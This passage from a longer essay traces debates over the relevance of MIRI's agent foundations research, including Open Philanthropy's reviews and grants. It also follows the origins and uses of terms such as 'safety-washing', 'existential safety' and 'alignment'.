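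The dialogue explains clearly why useful research can look irrelevant. But its readers know that orbits turned out to matter for spaceflight, while nobody knows whether logical induction will matter for AI. Readers of Jon Gauthier's story about horse manure in New York likewise know the outcome, which is that the planners' work became useless. Larks enjoyed the dialogue but doubted that it would convince many outsiders.

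### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Open Philanthropy, which wanted to fund work on catastrophic AI risk, made the most serious attempt to judge the relevance of MIRI's research. In 2016, it asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five items, all on agent foundations. Four of them, including an early, unpublished version of logical induction, were about uncertainty over mathematical facts. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

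Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, and assigned two of them to each of the four written papers. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Logical induction got no outside review because it wasn't written up and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard it presented and wrote reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Then the staff and advisers met for a day.

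Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". An exception was the paper on self-reasoning, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The staff thought the total output was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student in one to three years without a supervisor. They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, much more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might support. The advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

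All four advisers had co-written "Concrete Problems", which has six authors. The outside academics were there to help judge progress, so the verdict on relevance came mainly from Open Philanthropy's staff and from people who had just published a different research agenda. The verdict could still be right, since someone who understands a rival approach is often the best-informed critic available, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most hopeful about MIRI. But the reviewers' judgment partly reflected their own taste in research. Larks saw a conflict of interest on the other side and found the disclosures of personal ties between the funder and MIRI "painful to read".

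Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The prediction came true, but if MIRI was also right about the reason, the review could reveal almost nothing about the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem and said it saw no compelling alternative way to assess the work.

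Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. Its staff made the grant partly because they might have misjudged the research, and because they valued having some people in the field look for ways that standard approaches could fail. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem and compensate it for the time its staff had spent on the review. They thought one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

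A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, since it had by then funded other groups. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research, and it had become more confident only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed, but the review showed that a well-qualified outsider could be. However, the researcher had reviewed the quality of a theorem, and whether powerful AI would ever need it remained an open question.

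### What would have changed Dewey's mind?

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, with the warning that some of it was very likely mistaken. He called the research by its technical name, "highly reliable agent design", which Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later described as one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety. After more than 100 hours of work by Open Philanthropy's staff on the case for it, he settled on a simple version:

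1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Designers should therefore work out such an account first.

This argument is a case for basic science and doesn't depend on any particular failure or theorem. Dewey mentioned the good record of Faraday, Einstein and Turing, who worked on things that puzzled them and found truths nobody could have predicted. A list of successes doesn't show how often such work leads nowhere. He agreed that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but doubted that an account of ideal reasoning would apply to the first advanced systems. He put the chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help to align them at about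 20%, even if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered the figure to about 10% after allowing for other research, especially on training systems to reason as people do or in ways people would approve of.

Dewey said he would raise his estimate if he saw someone use a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a working AI system, but he had found no such case. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a description of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power, and the most he could say for it was that two accomplished researchers found it inspiring. He thought that trying to apply such a description to a real system would be very informative. The claim that agent foundations would be useful could therefore be tested, at least for AI resembling the systems of 2017. However, much of his remaining hope came from the possibility that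 advanced AI would be quite different, and he admitted he didn't know how to gain much evidence about that case.

He also saw the research's low support among AI researchers as a mark against it, since other problems MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction, had attracted academics. But he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. Low support can mean that work is poor, or that it was written outside universities in an unfamiliar style.

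Krakovna offered a defence that did not depend on settling these questions. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum summary, quotes her August 2017 argument that the field should spread its efforts over different assumptions about the future, and that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. This is a sensible reason to fund some of the work, but it applies equally to any other unusual approach with a small chance of being right, so it can't help a donor decide how much to give.

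### Secrecy, and what became of the research

MIRI's work became harder to judge in November 2018, when it decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared some might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Larks reported that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year apart from a few explanatory pieces and some papers its researchers co-wrote.

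Larks found this "very awkward". Donors shouldn't push researchers into publishing something dangerous, and if secret work is necessary then someone has to do it. But a donor who pays anyone claiming to have important secrets will also pay charlatans. Larks suggested that an institute that publishes nothing might instead have failed to produce anything, enjoy the feeling of having exciting secrets, or be doing something it shouldn't. Large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it hadn't told Larks. Larks had given to MIRI for years but decided not to in 2018 because of the lack of disclosure.

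In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2.65 million and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It granted another $7.7 million in 2020. Together with the first two grants, this brought its total funding for MIRI to about $14.6 million, even though it had found the institute's research very hard to assess.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main line of unpublished research, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and that its leaders had too little hope in it to continue. This research was separate from agent foundations, which went on for some years. The announcement counts against the view that theoretical or secret research can never fail by its own standards, because the people with the most reason to call the work a success could evidently tell it wasn't working and gave it up. But the work stayed private, so outsiders couldn't check why it failed, and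 other researchers learned little from the failure.

At the start of 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. By the time Barnett and his co-authors attacked Yudkowsky and Soares, the dispute was about whether governments should stop the development of superintelligence, and MIRI's theorems had little part in it. It is reasonable to demand better evidence for halting an industry than for funding a small mathematical institute, which was the earlier question.

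### Was the near-term promise any easier to refute?

"Concrete Problems" claimed that work on present systems would also help with much more powerful ones. Nobody could have refuted that between 2016 and 2019 either. The paper named no future system, set no date, and didn't say what result would show that the claim was wrong. A critic could dismiss progress in adversarial training as irrelevant to superintelligence, and a defender could respond to a lack of progress by saying that researchers needed more time.

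Open Philanthropy held MIRI to a stricter standard on this point than it held the alternative. It wanted "a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of MIRI's research before it would renew the 2016 grant in the longer term. Yet Open Philanthropy itself believed that safety research works best close to cutting-edge machine learning, and admitted that this belief was based mainly on its staff's and advisers' intuitions. Dewey likewise called his arguments for training systems to reason like people "pretty loose", though he thought they justified high confidence.

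Near-term researchers did have one real advantage: they could test smaller versions of what they promised. They had hoped that defences against tiny changes to images would also work against other attacks. That hope failed publicly within four years, and other researchers could change direction. Dewey described a comparable test for agent foundations, which was to use a theory of ideal reasoning to explain or fix a fault in a working system. He could find nobody who had done this successfully, and MIRI's researchers had little experience with working systems.

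A failure on small images didn't refute the larger promise, because its defenders could say that researchers had picked the wrong kind of attack. Barnett and his co-authors complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had much the same flexibility. Critch's objection also applies to near-term researchers. No matter how many intermediate tests they pass, they will still have to judge whether the lessons apply to a system whose first serious failure might be the last.

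Open Philanthropy's advisers did agree on one judgement with a time limit, that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. Halfway through that period, the leading systems all come from deep learning, and MIRI has turned to other work. If transformative AI does arrive by 2036, people can check whether its designers used anything from either programme to try to make it safe.

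## Where do the terms "safety-washing" and "existential safety" come from?

No one could prove in advance that either near-term work or agent foundations would make a powerful AI system safe, so people could claim more safety than they had delivered. Critics now call such claims "safety-washing". The term spread only from 2022, mostly through people accusing companies of misleading the public, though it sounds like a summary of the complaints of 2016 to 2019. By 2022, some researchers who worried about extinction had begun to say "existential safety" instead of relying on the name "AI safety".

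### Greenwashing and ethics washing

The "-washing" in "safety-washing" comes from environmental politics. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, define greenwash as "communication that misleads people into forming overly positive beliefs" about an organisation's environmental practices or products. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the term in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving money on laundry. Reusing towels does save water, but the request can still give people too high an opinion of the hotel, so greenwashing doesn't have to involve a false statement.

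The term "ethics washing" applied the idea to AI in 2018. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, the technology policy researcher Wagner (2018) credited the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May that year. Wagner argued that governments and companies were presenting ethics as an easy substitute for regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the scandal over 1.6 million people's health data, which the company had received without a legal basis.

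Wagner thought corporate ethics could be genuine, and he proposed six conditions for taking a programme seriously. They include early involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law. Anyone can check whether a company meets these conditions. Nobody drew up a comparable list for safety-washing when that term came into use.

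The best-known early accusation of ethics washing came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and one of 52 experts the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted four ethics experts in the group and 26 representatives of companies and their lobbying associations. Metzinger told them that ethics washing meant taking part in an ethical debate to delay or prevent laws. He also suspected governments of using ethics as a substitute for regulation. That April, he urged universities to take control of the debate away from industry, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

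Metzinger had lost two arguments inside the group. He and a colleague had drawn up "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI, such as scoring citizens or running AI systems without disclosing that they are AI. Industry representatives got the phrase removed from the guidelines. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, including systems so intelligent that they become independent of people. He considered this very unlikely but thought the guidelines shouldn't ignore it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. It was reduced to a footnote that mentions superintelligence and many members' view that such risks are unrealistic.

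In an article that month, excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". He was one of the people who did most to publicise the term "ethics washing", and he wanted more attention paid to superintelligence. Ethicists, not companies, had threatened to leave over the issue. Within a few years, other writers on ethics applied the term to concern about superintelligence.

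A controversy at Google gave the term "ethics washing" more publicity. O'Brien and Lerman (2019), in *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the company had appointed a board of outside advisers on AI in late March and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. Wagner told them that ethics washing meant "using ethics as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". Oren Etzioni, the sceptic who had praised "Concrete Problems", thought such initiatives were positive overall but still unproven. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on the board, doubted that it was just for show. She thought companies feared liability and wanted to show that they had tried their best. If she was right, the board could be both a real precaution and a public display, and outsiders would struggle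 to tell how much of each.

Around the start of 2019, Obradovich, Powers and colleagues suggested a broader term, "machinewashing", in *Beware corporate ‘machinewashing’ of AI*. They used it for publicity that creates "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". Their examples included Google's seven AI principles and an advisory panel at the German software company SAP that included a theologian. They listed fatal crashes of self-driving vehicles and racial bias in criminal sentencing among the public's concerns about AI. So they already suspected companies of offering empty reassurance about safety, but they didn't call it safety-washing.

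### Who first said "safety-washing"?

Workplace safety researchers had a similar word before AI researchers did. According to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Are wellbeing programs “safe washing” their OHS performance?* (2024), "safewash" first appeared in a 2016 paper by Sharron O'Neill, Jack Flanagan and Kevin Clarke on how companies misreport their safety performance to investors. Writers on the construction industry later used "safetywashing" in much the same sense.

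The evidence for early use of "safety-washing" about AI is one person's memory. Under a 2022 post about the word on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled hearing it a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018. The post's author, Adam Scholl, replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand and hadn't seen much. The commenter thought most of the conversations had been on Twitter and perhaps Slack. The recollection is plausible, since anyone who knew "greenwashing" and "ethics washing" could have made up the word, but no written example about AI from before 2020 has come to light. The commenter also didn't say whom people were accusing in 2018, so the recollection isn't evidence that anyone used the word against robustness researchers during the original dispute.

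Scholl's July 2022 post began with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron owns. By his account, Chevron spends little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them, though he warned in a footnote that his source was hostile to the company and might be misleading. He then argued that because alignment was attracting more money and attention every year, people would have more reason to "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are". He proposed calling this "safetywashing" because people find it easier to notice and avoid something that has a name.

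Scholl's one example was a newly launched company that planned to train AI models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood the argument, the work would help alignment because it involved collecting feedback about what people want, and because people often wish AI systems could act in the world more easily. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted that he had spoken to nobody at the company and knew only what was on its website.

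This accusation differs from the ones that Larks, Gauthier and the commenters on Sharkey's proposal made before 2020. Scholl's company was trying to make AI more capable and describing that as safety. He didn't mention adversarial training, fairness or "Concrete Problems". His definition is loose enough to cover a robustness researcher who exaggerates a paper's importance, but only if the researcher is misleading people. The earlier critics had complained mainly about confusion, which honest people can cause too.

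Some readers extended the idea of safety-washing to honest people. One had left a well-paid job to become a trainee in AI policy at the European Parliament, and had come to think that their motive was to do something that looked like contributing to safety. They were horrified that most people they spoke to in the field seemed to be making similar mistakes. Another reader doubted that a company like the one in Scholl's example could fool an intelligent person who examined its argument. They thought the company's claim served mainly to associate it with AI safety, and that few people had time to criticise every minor company that made such a claim.

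### Vaintrob's tactics and a sceptic's reply

In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob published a longer account on the Effective Altruism Forum. She had drafted it before she noticed Scholl's. She defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. A company could do this in several ways:

- It could choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrate on that.
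- It could talk about "safety" when it means other qualities that the public might want, such as being unbiased and not hateful.
- It could set up a safety team and feature it in the media, but give it little power.
- It could promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The second tactic comes closest to the label charge, because a company that uses it presents fairness work as safety work. But Vaintrob was accusing the company's publicists, and her complaint would stand even if the engineers who reduce bias had claimed nothing. One harm of safety-washing she listed was a false sense of security, which might lead people to do too little about the real danger. This states the signal charge more clearly than any of the critics had by 2019, though she offered no measurements either. She also pointed out, as the critics had not, that a company that wins public approval with a label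 has less reason to do the expensive work the label describes.

One reader thought the comparison with greenwashing was flawed because people can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. That makes it very hard to show objectively that a company has chosen the wrong one. The reader also argued that making present systems unbiased is relevant to making future ones harmless, and worried that people would use "safety-washing" to attack anyone who disagreed with them about which approach is best.

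Vaintrob accepted that this was a danger, but thought people should still distinguish between motives. One researcher might reduce sexist outputs as practice for preventing catastrophe. Another might care about sexism for its own sake, which she thought very good but a different project. A third might find AI safety too hard, switch to the more manageable problem of sexism, and still call the work safety, which she thought would cause confusion. The reader then added a fourth case, someone who takes misalignment seriously but finds the arguments for extinction flimsy, and so works on the harms of present systems. The reader shared this view, and wrote that such a person is "literally working on making AI safer" but could still be accused of safety-washing.

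The exchange shows that the term "safety-washing" is useful when people can check a company's claims against its conduct, such as when it announces a safety team and then ignores the team's advice. The term is less useful when a researcher sincerely believes that robustness will matter for advanced AI, because there may be no deception to expose, and the accusation only restates the disagreement about which research matters.

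### The word turned on the AI safety summit

In November 2023 Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, used the term "safety washing" against people worried about superintelligence. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park at the start of the month. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Dobbe argued that the summit looked increasingly like safety washing because its focus on existential risk and "frontier models", the most capable AI systems, drew attention away from well-documented harms and human rights violations.

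Dobbe also objected on technical grounds, calling a "safe frontier model" a contradiction in terms. He comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that developed methods for software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Its practitioners hold that software becomes unsafe when it grows so complex that nobody understands what it should and shouldn't do, and so nobody can vouch for it. They treat safety as a property of the whole system of people, machines and surroundings in which the software operates. Dobbe wrote that OpenAI's alignment team was using human feedback to make a model's output more acceptable and reliable, and that more reliable software isn't necessarily safer.

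Dobbe expected certification to make matters worse, and compared it with a food scandal at Peanut Corporation of America. The company had a certification system, but when tests began to find salmonella, its chief executive ordered staff to repeat them until one came back negative. Nine people died. Dobbe thought AI companies might likewise test a model repeatedly until it passed, but this was a prediction, not evidence that any had done so.

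Dobbe's first objection would have annoyed Larks, but the second partly overlaps with MIRI's view. Dobbe and MIRI both held that engineers can make a system behave better in tests without making it safe. MIRI feared that a capable system would find strategies its designers had overlooked. Dobbe dismissed the idea of machines outsmarting people and feared instead that designers wouldn't understand what they were selling.

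Other writers on ethics went further than Dobbe. An article in Public Seminar (2024) called longtermism, the view that priority should go to effects on the far future, "itself a form of 'ethics washing'", because it leads people to avoid more pressing issues. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists complaints that the two camps make about each other. Ethics researchers said that companies had penalised some of them professionally for raising concerns about algorithms, and that the same companies now invested heavily in worries about extinction, or at least claimed to take them seriously. If so, the researchers had reason to suspect that companies found extinction more comfortable to discuss. But a company's reasons for liking an argument don't show that the argument is wrong, and people worried about extinction can raise the same suspicion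 about companies that prefer to discuss bias.

### Would a questionnaire help?

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, the machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his collaborators proposed a remedy called an "x-risk sheet", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk from AI fill in this questionnaire and attach it to the paper. They explain how the work is supposed to help and give evidence that it does more than make AI more capable. Hendrycks's group had begun to attach the sheets to its own papers.

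A critic on LessWrong thought frequent use of the sheets would increase safety-washing by pressing researchers to talk about safety when they had nothing to say. The critic remembered similar forms from psychology classes, where students mostly ran the experiments they wanted and then twisted their answers to fit just before the deadline. The critic's example was one of the group's own papers, on getting AI to forecast events. The argument in its sheet was that better forecasts could help political leaders cope with the turbulence that AI creates. The critic had worked full-time on a forecasting platform for about two years and had stopped, believing that the work didn't really matter for alignment, and thought researchers could write a story that general for almost any AI paper.

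Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers would make such claims anyway, in conversations and funding applications where they could tailor them to the listener. A sheet puts one version in writing, in a standard format that lets other people challenge particular answers. This person wouldn't want every conference to require the sheets, but saw less danger in requiring them for papers presented as AI safety work or used to seek safety funding.

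Both sides agreed that authors would be tempted to exaggerate, but they differed over whether anyone would read the answers critically. On a sheet, authors write the kind of explanation that Riedel, after sorting papers for the 2020 database, thought could mislead a non-expert. Ren and colleagues later wanted benchmark designers to publish correlations, which are harder to embellish because other people can recalculate them.

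### Later uses, and OpenAI's vocabulary

People worried about catastrophe soon accused governments of safety-washing too. In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the term to that February's AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit without "safety" in its name. The summit's declaration covered safety in one paragraph, headed "Trust and Safety". The writer thought AI safety had become influential enough for politicians and companies to say they supported it, but not influential enough to make them do more. One reader was surprised that the draft said so little about Anthropic, since many people in the community had money or friends in AI companies. As late as March 2026, an attack on schemes for evaluating AI linked to Scholl's post.

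The most detailed evidence about a company's language comes from Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, counted how often certain words appeared each year, and read the articles that mentioned ethics.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Website articles with any form of the word "ethics" | 16 of 424 (3.8%) |
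| OpenAI research publications with any form of the word | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |
| Mentions of "ethics" on the website in 2024, its highest year | 7 |
| Mentions of "safe" or "safety" on the website in 2024 | 687 |
| Mentions of "risk" on the website in 2024 | 386 |

The website article that mentioned ethics most often announced a new chief compliance officer, and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

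From 2016 to 2018 OpenAI rarely used the word "safety" on its website, and one phrase it did use was "concrete safety problem". In 2019 many of the mentions concerned Safety Gym. In 2023 and 2024 the count rose about fivefold as the company wrote about risks, governance and its safety and security committee. OpenAI thus used the word at first largely for near-term technical work, and later as general corporate vocabulary. The yearly figures are raw totals, however, so they would have risen somewhat if OpenAI had simply published more.

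Wilfley and colleagues concluded that they had found significant "ethics washing", and didn't use the term "safety-washing". Their counts fit that conclusion poorly, because Wagner defines ethics washing as pretending to do ethical things, and OpenAI hardly mentioned ethics. The counts are better evidence that OpenAI chose to discuss responsibility in terms of safety and risk. Showing that this was safety-washing would require comparing OpenAI's statements with its actions, and Wilfley and colleagues recommend such comparisons as future work.

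### Why "existential safety"?

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger chose a narrower term, "existential safety", in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They focused on human extinction because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone agrees is important to prevent, whereas discussion of other global catastrophes from AI involved a great deal of speculation. They avoided tying the danger to superintelligence because they thought an AI system might cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

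Critch and Krueger said they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length, though they had reviewed both of MIRI's agendas and "Concrete Problems". One of several possible reasons they gave was that most work relevant to extinction also helps with smaller problems, and researchers explain it in terms of those problems because they are more concrete. This offers an innocent explanation for how the meaning of "AI safety" became so broad. Amodei and his co-authors may have written about cleaning robots simply because readers can picture one. Critch and Krueger called the overlap "a feature, not a bug", since it might lead to collaboration.

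They wrote that AI systems in use in 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but that those systems did raise safety problems, such as self-driving car crashes, whose solutions might carry over to more powerful systems. The 2020 systems also raised problems that people didn't usually call safety, such as fairness and accountability, which they wrote could become matters of survival once AI had enough influence over the world.

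For the second step, Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones "could yield a false sense of security". They combined the delivery charge with something close to the signal charge, and stated both more directly than the critics had. But their warning was conditional, and they named no technique that had already misled anyone. They treated the question of which methods would carry over to more powerful systems as a good source of research problems.

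"Existential safety" therefore covers only the largest harms, unlike "AI safety", but in some ways it includes a broader range of research. Critch and Krueger examined 29 research directions and didn't require any of them to count as safety or ethics research. Critch divided the subject the same way later that year, which led him to score fairness above robustness.

The term "existential safety" appealed to people on both sides of the arguments about safety-washing. One of Scholl's readers wanted everyone to use it more often, and the sceptic who had argued with Vaintrob thought it would clear up a lot of confusion. But another reader in the same discussion as the sceptic accused Google and OpenAI of "existential safety washing", meaning that the companies had placated the people most worried about extinction by employing teams to work on it. A more precise name makes it harder to pass off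 work on bias as work on extinction, but a company can still employ a few people to work on extinction and then take little notice of them.

### "Notkilleveryoneism" and the stretching of "alignment"

Others thought "existential safety" would lose its specific meaning as "AI safety" had, because listeners tended to drop the first word. One LessWrong participant added that some communities used "safety" to refer to problems such as harassment. The participant would have been happy to rename the Alignment Forum if anyone could find an easy-to-say version of "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum".

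The usual form of this half-serious coinage was "AI notkilleveryoneism". It is very hard to dilute, because no one could mistake a better lane-keeping system for an attempt to stop AI from killing everyone. But by April 2023, a LessWrong post had complained that the word sounded dumb. It was deliberately not the kind of name Amodei's generation had wanted, one they could use in front of colleagues who laughed at Skynet.

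The name also suited the very low standard that some pessimists had set. Yudkowsky had written, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment". One researcher who followed him would call an AGI "safe" if using it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. The researcher believed that meeting this standard was most of the difficulty, and that reducing the risk further would then be fairly easy. They disliked the term "AI safety" because it suggested that a harmless but useless machine would count as success. They preferred "alignment", but thought that word was also losing its meaning and might soon need replacing.

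People disagreed about whether "alignment" originally had a narrow meaning. One participant in the discussion about names, who recalled a long debate with Paul Christiano, thought people had first used "AI alignment" broadly and not very precisely, and Christiano had later attached it to his narrower question of what a system is trying to do. After the debate, Christiano began to call his version "intent alignment". Christiano replied that some people had used the word more broadly, but that it hadn't clearly had a broader meaning. He pointed out that under Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital, alignment would include making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war. He thought very few people at the time would have called that alignment. He first dismissed the Arbital page as too late to matter, then found that it was older than he had thought and accepted it as evidence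 of early broad use.

Companies broadened the meaning of "alignment" further. OpenAI's website hardly mentioned the word before 2019 but used it 57 times in 2022, by Wilfley and colleagues' count. Another participant in the discussion about names observed that researchers in industry now said "alignment" when they adjusted a model to make it more knowledgeable or better at what customers wanted, and sometimes presented this as respect for human values. This usage is much further from MIRI's problem than the cleaning robot was. It also explains how the "alignment" benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined could include a test of pleasant conversation.

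Ethics researchers had their own objection to the broad use. Bristow and colleagues pointed out that calling a biased decision about a person's job or credit a "misalignment" is a euphemism for an injustice. The word also suggests that engineers can bring two well-defined things into line, but people disagree about whose preferences an AI should follow, and it may not be possible to satisfy them all.
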